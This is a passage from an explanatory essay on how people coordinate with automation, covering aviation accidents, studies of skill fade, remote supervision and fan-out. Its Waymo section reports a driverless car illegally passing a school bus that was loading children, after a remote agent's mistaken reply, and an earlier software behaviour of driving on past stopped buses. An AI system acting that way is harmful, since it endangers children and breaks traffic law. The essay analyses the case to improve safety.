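The co-pilot who was not flying tried to fix the problem by switching his colleague's display to a different source of airspeed. This prolonged the problem, because the original source was about to recover.

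Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which was based on setting a suitable pitch (the angle of the nose) and engine thrust. They had practised a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many messages they now saw, and they had never trained for it at high altitude. The aircraft was in a control mode that would more or less hold level flight without nose-up or nose-down input. The pilot flying needed to correct the roll gently, but he moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and raised the nose to 11 degrees.

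A pilot who had been flying by hand would have known the pitch and thrust keeping the aircraft level, and could have held them when the airspeed readings disappeared. The automatic thrust control had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly, leaving the engines at 84 per cent on their main power gauge when level flight needed 95. A pilot who had made that reduction by hand would have been more likely to remember to reverse it.

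The captain returned to the cockpit a minute and a half into the emergency. The aircraft was still close to the altitude it had been at when he left, but it was falling fast, and the co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The stall warning had stopped because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again, which silenced the warning.

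The out-of-the-loop problem explains only part of this. The crew had been paying attention and changed course slightly to avoid weather two minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The BEA thought that any crew would have been surprised. It also found that other crews who lost their airspeed in cruise had not applied the emergency procedure, and that almost all of those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Misunderstanding the failure was therefore common. The big difference was that those other aircraft stayed close to their flight paths, while flight 447 made a long climb.

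### Whether more automation makes failure worse

A single accident cannot show how performance changes with the amount of automation, so researchers have compared different designs in experiments. In 1995, Endsley and a colleague had people do a navigation task with an expert system, software that recommends decisions using stored rules. People worked at several levels of control, from making the decisions themselves to leaving them to the software. When the software later failed, those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The experimenters attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working through it.

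Endsley and Kaber found in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that people recovered less well from automation failures if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. People who only approve a machine's actions may therefore be poorly prepared to take over.

In 2014 Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test the lumberjack effect, the idea that more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. They ranked the designs in each experiment once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With three designs, swapping one neighbouring pair in otherwise identical rankings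 gives a score of one third.

The average score was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the automation broke down. The pattern looked stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, when researchers compared software that only analysed information with software that also selected an action. But the −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured how people coped after a breakdown. The scores also don't measure the size of an effect, so a design that slowed people's recovery by one second in every experiment would score the same as one that slowed it by a minute.

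Only three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations, and most used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews used software that helped them carry out procedures at different levels of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and by the researchers' measure they became more aware of the situation.

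*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already described this experiment and three others. In an earlier test, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the decline they had expected was not there.

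Wickens and colleagues object that in the 2020 experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the software continued to work. If the software helps people manage faults, more of it should help when a valve sticks. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives wrong instructions. They also point out that:

- the awareness test asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were;
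- the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures;
- with eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real effect;
- the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation.

The first objection could reconcile much of the evidence. A supervisor whose tools still work when the plant fails has less to do than one who must also take over the work of failed tools. Professional crews also have training and colleagues to help them, and in a control room they often have minutes to recover, whereas flight 447 was outside its safe flying limits in less than a minute.

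Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that results from simple tasks therefore cannot predict how people will perform in a power station. Their argument is a good reason to run more tests in realistic settings, but the existing tests are too few and too small to rule out a trade-off. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, confirmed some laboratory findings with experts in a realistic simulation of railway signalling. For now, designers should expect trouble when a machine suddenly hands back its work, but should not assume it when the machine keeps working while something else fails.

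### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Experiments on automation failure usually last hours, but skills can fade over years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

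This suggests that an airline could give its pilots plenty of practice flying by hand and still leave them unprepared to take over. A pilot who spends half an hour hand-flying the headings an instructor gives is practicing the skill that had declined least.

A 2025 study attracted attention because it seemed to show doctors' skills fading within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it.

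Critics pointed out that the study did not randomly assign patients, and that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which was below the rate before the software was introduced. Such software usually helps doctors find more growths, so the lower rate suggests that something else had changed, perhaps the patients or the workload. The study justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that the software made the doctors less skilled.

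People who start work after a task has been automated may never learn to do it themselves. Bainbridge noted the concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a modern test of this problem, in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python software library that was new to them. Half were given an AI assistant, but they were not significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards, they averaged 50 per cent, while those without the assistant averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find out why code does not work.

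People who asked the assistant to explain things generally scored higher than those who had it write the code. A short task with one library cannot show what happens over a career, and programmers may not need to know every library they use. But programmers who supervise coding agents need to be able to debug, because they will need that skill when an agent gets stuck or produces code that fails.

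### Practice, simulators and automatic responses

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Some may want to. She knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Regular practice would maintain their handling skills and their sense of how the process behaves, although it would reduce efficiency somewhat and might introduce errors. Operators would also get practice only in conditions where managers are willing to turn the automation off. Airline pilots can fly by hand on a clear approach, but the BEA found that they had essentially no experience of doing so at cruising altitude, where the crew of flight 447 had to.

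Bainbridge expected some managers to find manual practice laughable, and they would then have to pay for simulators instead. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Still pictures can teach people to recognise faults that show as a steady pattern on the control panel, if there is time to wait for the pattern. Learning to recognise faults that show as changes takes a moving simulation, and learning to react quickly and accurately takes a highly realistic one.

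No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to focus on general strategies, using events the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

The BEA found a similar weakness in airline training. Pilots more or less knew which failures to expect in a simulator session, so they learned the correct response without being surprised. They practised stalls at low altitude, expecting the warning and having already prepared the recovery. After the accident, the BEA recommended regular exercises in stall recovery and manual handling, including at high altitude. Training pilots to handle surprise is harder, because those who have had one unexpected stall in a simulator will expect the next.

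Bainbridge suggested that when operators have a little time but not enough to think, they could "buy time" with responses they have practised until automatic. If a failure requires more actions than a person can perform in time, the machine should do some of them, and if the failure develops within seconds, the machine has to respond alone.

Automatic responses need reliable information, and flight 447's autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable airspeed readings. But the aircraft could still measure its pitch and control its engines, so a computer could in principle have set and held a safe pitch and thrust while the pilots worked out what was wrong. It would not have had to do this for long, because all three airspeed displays were working again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

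## The coordination work that designers leave out

Giving a machine a task creates new work for the people around it. They have to tell it what to do, keep track of what it is doing, work out what it will do next and redirect it when plans change. David Woods and others argue that designers count the task the machine takes over but leave out this work, and so overestimate how much work the machine saves.

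Suppose a plant buys a robot to inspect a pipe, a job that takes a technician 20 minutes by hand. The technician now spends four minutes giving the robot its route and six checking its pictures. One inspection in ten goes wrong and takes 40 minutes to sort out, which adds an average of four minutes to each. Each inspection therefore takes 14 minutes of the technician's time, a saving of six. The robot may still be worth buying, but anyone who budgeted for a saving of 20 minutes overestimated it by a factor of more than three. The average also doesn't show when the extra work arrives. If the robot tends to get stuck when the plant is in trouble, the technician loses 40 minutes when there is little time to spare.

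### The substitution myth

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed eleven things that either people or machines do better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Designers have used lists like this ever since to divide work between people and machines. Human factors researchers call them MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

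In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that even carefully refined lists of this kind cannot help people and machines coordinate. The lists rest on the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Automation changes how people do their jobs and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

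An officer who plots a ship's position by hand at sea takes bearings on landmarks and draws lines on a chart. An electronic system plots the position faster and more often, so a Fitts-style list would give it the task. But an officer taking bearings also looks at the coast and would notice a missing buoy. With the electronic system, the officer has to choose its alarm settings and know which sensor it is using. When the Royal Majesty's equipment switched from satellite fixes to estimates, the crew needed to notice a kind of change that does not occur in navigation by hand.

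In his 2015 slides, Woods sets out the benefits that designers promise beside what he says happens in operation. The examples in the last column show how each might apply to an airliner:

| Promised benefit | What happens, according to Woods | On an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Better results from the same system | People's roles and practices change | Pilots do less flying and more programming and checking |
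| Less work | New mental work appears, often at bad times | The crew reprogram the route just before landing |
| Attention focused on the right answer | People have more to follow and find it harder to put together | The crew track the aircraft and several computers |
| Less need for knowledge and training | People need new knowledge and more practice | Pilots learn to fly and also learn how the autopilot's settings interact |
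| A machine that works alone | Success depends on teamwork with people | The autopilot flies well only if the crew's entries match their intentions |
| The same feedback as before | People need new kinds of feedback | A pilot can no longer feel how hard the autopilot is correcting |
| Flexibility | Extra features and options bring new ways to fail | One dial controls different things at different times |
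| Fewer human errors | Machines are brittle and coordination breaks down | Wrong control movements fall, but misunderstandings of the autopilot appear |

The table lists tendencies without rates, so designers cannot use it to estimate how much work to expect. Some substitutions also do nearly what their designers promised. An automatic gearbox takes over gear changes and leaves most of the driving as it was. Drivers seldom need to know which gear the car is in, because little else they do depends on it. The belief in substitution becomes a myth when the machine's task is closely connected to other people's tasks.

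### What working together requires

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) tries to specify what coordination involves. Gary Klein is a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, and Woods is one of his co-authors. The paper extends Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, driving in traffic and coaching American football. It counts people as engaged in joint activity if they intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms don't meet this definition, because neither one's playing depends on the other's.

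One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going nearly as far, so he plans to follow her.

When one driver follows another, they first need an agreement to cooperate, which Klein and colleagues call a basic compact. If a friend tells Alice that Bob will be following but nobody tells Bob that she has agreed, he may see her turn into side streets, decide that she is lost and give up. She may then circle back to look for him. The agreement also restricts Alice, who has to drive more slowly, pass up a quicker but more complicated route and tell Bob before she abandons the plan.

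Alice and Bob also have to be predictable to each other. Alice can signal early and avoid driving through a light as it changes, but she then gives up chances to save time. They need to be directable too, meaning that either can get the other to change course. If Bob flashes his headlights because he needs petrol, it helps only if Alice is checking her mirror and is willing to stop.

All of this takes less effort when partners have common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. A relay runner can announce the baton with a single word because both runners have practised the handover. Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what the partners knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and the current state of the activity. Someone who joins late may see the current state clearly but not know the history. When the captain of Air France flight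 447 returned to the cockpit, the instruments were working, but he had missed the minute and a half of events that explained their readings.

Common ground is never perfect, so partners have to keep testing and repairing it. They remind each other of things, report changes the other may have missed and watch for signs of confusion. This takes time and attention away from the task. A team that cannot spare either may choose a simpler plan.

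Even a short message can fail at four points, because the recipient has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. A good reply gives evidence about several of these steps at once. If Alice phones to say "turn left at the church" and Bob replies "the one with the scaffolding?", she learns that he heard her and which church he has in mind, which is much more than she would learn from a "yes".

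When a pilot enters a new altitude, the autopilot display usually shows the number to confirm that the computer received it. The display may not show whether the aircraft will climb as the pilot expects. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) therefore argue that systems should be designed from the start so that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it fluently when they see a need.

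### Who does the adjusting

When people work with machines, the people do most of the adjusting. A co-pilot who sees the captain struggling will hold back a routine question, offer to take the radio or mention a problem before it becomes serious. An ordinary autopilot cannot detect when the captain is struggling, so the captain has to adapt to its timing and rules.

This extra effort can hide poor design. Christoffersen and Woods observe that investigators traditionally blame human error when a person and a machine fail together, though many such pairs perform adequately only because people make up for the machine's "uncommunicative and uncooperative" behaviour. If operators work around a fault a thousand times and fail once, the operating record contains only the one human error.

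Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, and Woods watched doctors at one hospital adapt to a new computerised monitor for heart surgery in the 1990s. It combined several older devices into one screen with many possible displays. Rearranging the screen for each phase of an operation meant working through menus when the patient most needed the doctors' attention, so they set up a fixed layout beforehand, learned a few safe routines and avoided touching the controls at critical moments. The monitor worked, partly because the doctors had stopped using the flexibility its designers had built in.

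Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, called automation "clumsy" when it saves work in quiet periods and adds it in busy ones. The flight management computer saves work during a long cruise, when the crew already have little to do. But if air traffic control changes the runway when the aircraft is 15 nautical miles from landing at 180 knots, the crew have five minutes left. A pilot who takes 90 seconds to enter and check the new approach spends 30 per cent of that time looking at a keypad. Before these computers, the crew would have tuned a radio and turned. Many crews now do something similar by switching to a simpler setting or flying by hand, but they have to judge for themselves when using the computer takes more work than it saves.

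A machine can also fail as a partner by communicating too little. Woods and his colleagues call automation "strong and silent" when it can do a great deal without instruction and reports little of what it does. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 fit this description. It masked the plane's engine trouble and gave no warning that it was close to its limit.

Designers often try to warn crews that an automated system is nearing its limits by setting an alarm at a fixed threshold. Suppose an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 30 degrees. An alarm at 8 degrees will sound in ordinary turbulence, and crews will learn to ignore it. An alarm at 28 degrees may leave them only seconds to prepare. A human co-pilot would do better by mentioning that the aircraft needed much more correction than usual for such a calm night. To do this, the co-pilot has to know what is usual and what the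 captain has already noticed.

Newer systems adjust more to their users. A software agent based on a language model can take a correction in ordinary words, ask what an instruction meant and describe its plan before acting. But the user still does most of the adjusting, by writing down the conventions and history that a colleague would already know and by checking that the agent's description matches what it did.

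### Surprises in the cockpit

Pilots gave researchers some of the earliest good evidence of coordination trouble. Woods lists questions that operators ask about automation, such as "What's it doing?", "What will it do next?" and "How did we get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to its inputs. The same dial can control the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode can set one when they mean to set the other.

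Confusion between two autopilot modes is a likely explanation for the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at their speed. But the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where the entry "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended about four times as steeply as they intended and hit a mountain.

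When Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757 in the 1980s, 55 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft. That figure includes harmless surprises and does not show how often they happened. Nadine Sarter and Woods followed up with a more direct test in 1994, putting 20 airline pilots in a simulator of the Boeing 737-300's automation and asking them, among other things, to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 failed to disconnect the automatic thrust control, which at that speed could have pushed the thrust levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back.

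The pilots were qualified and handled the automation well enough in normal operations. Sarter and Woods found that they had trouble mostly in unusual and time-critical situations, where they had gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked or could not apply what they knew. The automation could also change mode without a direct command, for example on reaching a target altitude or when another setting changed. Pilots had to anticipate these changes or notice them on a small text display.

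Sarter and Woods later surveyed 167 pilots of the more highly automated Airbus A320 and collected many more reports of surprises. The studies show that pilots were doing difficult mental work that no designer had listed as a task. A small simulator study and a collection of pilots' reports cannot show that automation made flying more dangerous overall. Airline accident rates fell during the decades when these cockpits spread, and automation probably contributed to the decline.

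### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, hit the sea wall just short of a runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The NTSB reported that the crew thought the automatic thrust control, or autothrottle, was controlling their speed when it was not.

The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the pilots had to manage the descent themselves. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew have set. They had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb.

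The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In the mode then active, moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into "hold", where it left the levers in their new position and no longer controlled the speed. The display showed the change, but nobody noticed. The pilot later told investigators he had believed the autothrottle would add power if the aircraft became too slow, which it would have done in some other modes.

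The pilot was relying on the autothrottle to control the speed, but under the autothrottle's rules that was his job. Either arrangement would have been safe if the pilot's understanding had matched those rules.

The mistake was hard to spot at first because the aircraft had been too fast. At 500 feet, its speed was close to the target of 137 knots and would have looked normal at a glance, but the engines were still idling and the aircraft was slowing down. By 200 feet, the crew could see that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The speed fell to about 103 knots. Lift at a given wing angle varies with the square of the speed, so the wings could produce only (103/137)², or about 57 per cent, of their lift at the target speed.

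The autothrottle's behavior also depended on whether each pilot's flight director, a display that shows where to steer, was switched on. If both had been off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling the speed, but the instructor's was on. To predict what the thrust levers would do, the pilot flying therefore needed to know the autopilot mode, the autothrottle mode and the position of a switch on the other side of the cockpit.

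The NTSB mainly blamed the crew, citing their handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the speed and the delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. This seems fair. The airspeed was displayed in front of both pilots, and checking it, a basic part of any landing, would have caught the error. But a test pilot from the US aviation regulator had already raised concerns about similar autothrottle behaviour while evaluating the Boeing 787, so the confusion was foreseeable. A simpler rule for who controlled the speed would have made the error less likely.

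### A school bus in Austin

Coordination is harder still when the person is a thousand miles away and joins for a few seconds. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such case. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus signaling this way and to stay stopped.

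An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere advise the car without driving it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and then the car behind it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

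In February, Waymo described how its remote assistance works in a letter to a US senator, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has published. Agents do not watch the cars. They answer a request within seconds and go back to a pool to wait for another, probably from a different car. Combined with the NTSB's account, this gives a fair picture of who had what information:

| | Information available | Information missing |
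|---|---|---|
| The car | Its sensor readings, the events since it stopped, and what it would do after each answer | A settled classification of the bus and its signals, and the agent's reason for saying "No" |
| The agent | A one-line question and whatever the car sent with it | Any experience of the scene before the request |
| The bus driver | Children were boarding, and the lights and stop arms were on | Any way to tell the agent or the car directly |

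The NTSB has not said what images the agent saw or whether the screen showed what would happen after each answer. But the question had several weaknesses. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. "Active signals" might refer to the flashing lights, the stop arms or both. The wording also left out that the car had stopped for the bus and might drive on if the answer was no. An agent who was unsure had no obvious way to say so in a yes-or-no reply.

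A colleague in the passenger seat could have answered the question more safely. They would have seen the bus pull up, and the driver could have asked, "Are you sure? Its arms are out." The remote agent had not seen the bus arrive and had no such chance to correct a misunderstanding. The reply showed the car's software only that the agent had received the question, not that they had understood it or looked at the right vehicle.

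The car also did not have to treat the answer as final. Suppose its software had estimated a 90 per cent chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. A "No" is 19 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, so it would lower the odds that they were active from 9:1 to 9:19, a probability of about 32 per cent. Even if the software had started at 50 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that children were boarding. Waiting another half-minute does little harm, so on these invented numbers, the car should have stayed where it was or asked again.

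Waymo's letter says that the car can reject an agent's suggestions and refuses suggested paths that are unsafe. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven driverless-vehicle companies, says all seven gave similar assurances and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. I agree, though the doubt probably applies only to some kinds of advice. A car can use its sensors to detect a cyclist in a suggested path. But when it asks a person to classify something because it is unsure of its own classification, it has much less to check the answer against.

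In the report, Markey also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given them outdated information. Neither question seems the most promising, because the agent was in the United States, where Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds, and the bus was standing still.

The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is inaccurate, because the NTSB's preliminary report names no probable cause. The agent's reply was wrong and can reasonably be called human error, but that explains only one step. It does not explain why the car needed help with a bus in daylight and clear weather, why the question took the form it did, or why one wrong word was enough to send the car forward. If a company replaced the agent and changed nothing else, it would have the same problem the next time someone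 misread a picture.

The software had earlier mishandled school buses for a different reason. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes broke the law by driving on because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. The software was following a rule meant to make the cars considerate, and the trouble began after an update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January case.

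In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that one caused the other. If Shepardson is right, the software may have treated other drivers' lawbreaking as evidence that the bus was not loading. Shepardson also reports that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, and that Waymo refused. The people responsible for the children could see the problem but could not redirect the cars.

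In Waymo's defence, its car stopped when at least four other vehicles did not. The Austin district has recorded thousands of such violations in a school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief is confident its cars are safer around school buses than people are. That may be true, but human drivers far outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus, and none of these reports gives it.

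The NTSB has published no later findings on the January case. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators are also looking into another Austin incident, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* (2026). In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was complete. The inquiry involves 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If so, the company may have found a remedy that works, but citation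 counts leave out unrecorded violations.

### The case for dividing up tasks

Engineers can reasonably reply to Dekker and Woods that somebody has to decide what the machine will do. A team building a chemical plant must choose whether to put a motor on each valve, and asking how people and machines can work together does not settle that choice. Even a design that treats people and machines as partners divides the jobs between them.

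Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended Fitts's list in a 2014 article on why it has persisted. They judged it by criteria that philosophers use for scientific theories, such as plausibility, simplicity and scope, and concluded that it does well. In their view, it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that machines take over a function when they can do it better than people. The details have dated, since computers now remember facts better than people do, but the principle explains why autopilots hold altitude and pilots still deal with the unexpected. A simple approximation that is usually right can be more useful to a busy engineer than a richer account that offers no procedure.

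Dekker and Woods could accept most of this. Fitts's list helps a designer choose which tasks to automate, while their objection concerns how automating them changes everybody else's work. The autothrottle on flight 214 was better than a pilot at holding a steady speed, so the list would have correctly assigned it that job. But the list did not cover how the pilot would know when the autothrottle had stopped holding the speed. Designers make a mistake if they stop once they have divided the tasks. Engineers who go on to work out who needs to know what, and when, have largely met the criticism.

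A harder objection is that the coordination account may be too flexible to test, because almost any result fits the claim that automation "transforms" work. Busier operators can be taken as evidence that the machine created new work, and bored ones as evidence that it changed their role. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find something that one party did not know. If the Austin agent had taken two minutes to reply and a driver had run into the back of the waiting car, the theory could have explained that too. In 2004, Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised "complacency" and similar concepts for relabelling behaviour in ways that nobody could prove wrong, and Dekker's own ideas should have to pass the same test.

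Studies have tested and supported some versions of the account. If pilots miss mode changes because the cockpit makes them hard to observe, a more noticeable signal should help even without extra training. Aaron Sklar and Sarter tested this in 1999 by adding wrist vibrations to the usual visual display. Pilots in a simulator detected more of the unexpected mode changes and responded faster, without doing worse on their other tasks. In 2017, Robert de Boer and Dekker used a survey of airline pilots to compare two explanations of automation surprises, one based on failures in an individual pilot's thinking and the other on how pilots and automation make sense of a situation together. The second fitted better, though the evidence was pilots' own recollections and one of the researchers had long favoured that explanation.

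Klein and colleagues' requirement of interdependence also suggests that hidden work should be small when a machine's task hardly affects anyone else's, and should grow as more people depend on what the machine is doing. The automatic gearbox and the 777's autothrottle fit this pattern, but two chosen examples prove little. To test it properly, researchers would need to rate the interdependence of many tasks before automation and measure the extra work afterwards. Until then, the account is more useful to designers for deciding where to look for trouble than for predicting how much they will find.

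## One supervisor for many machines

A taxi company that replaces drivers with remote workers saves money when each worker looks after many cars. With one car per worker, it would save almost nothing. The coordination each car needs limits how many one worker can supervise. Suppose a remote worker costs $20 an hour. Supervision then costs $20 per car per hour with one car per worker, $2 with ten cars, and 50 cents with 40. Going from 40 to 80 saves only another 25 cents, so the company gets nearly all of the savings by the time each worker has 40 cars.

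Armed forces have the same aim. At the time of *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a military drone needed several people to operate it, and US defence planners hoped that one person would eventually control several drones.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once without loss of performance. It depends mainly on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, including finding out what is wrong.

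Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a robot runs on its own for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can supervise 1 + 10/2, or six, such robots. This number is called the fan-out. The person can attend to all six in 12 minutes and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. A car that someone steers by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

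Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one can affect the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for longer, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator ends up with less free time. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it may get less done.

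Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze for targets. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. Groups of eight raced for cash prizes, because some earlier volunteers had collected their pay without really trying. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles:

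| Robot | Crowded maze | Clearer maze | Crowded maze, smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

People kept more robots moving when the robots were more capable or the maze was clearer, and fewer when a small screen forced them to scroll. The results range from one robot to nine, so the number a person can supervise depends on the robots, the setting and the display. These were also short races for money, whereas a remote worker has to keep going for a whole shift.

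Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but the figures were much too high. People often redirected a robot early because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust it to find its own way. The researchers switched to "activity time", how long a robot makes progress between commands, and divided that by interaction time to get fan-out. A company that plans its staffing around how long its machines *can* run alone may likewise overestimate how many one person can supervise.

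### Time spent waiting

The simple formula assumes that a machine gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. The formula counts this wait as if it used up the supervisor's time, so it gives a conservative limit on how many machines one person can supervise. The limit is best suited to machines, such as drones, that may be in danger while they wait.

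In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. The last armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

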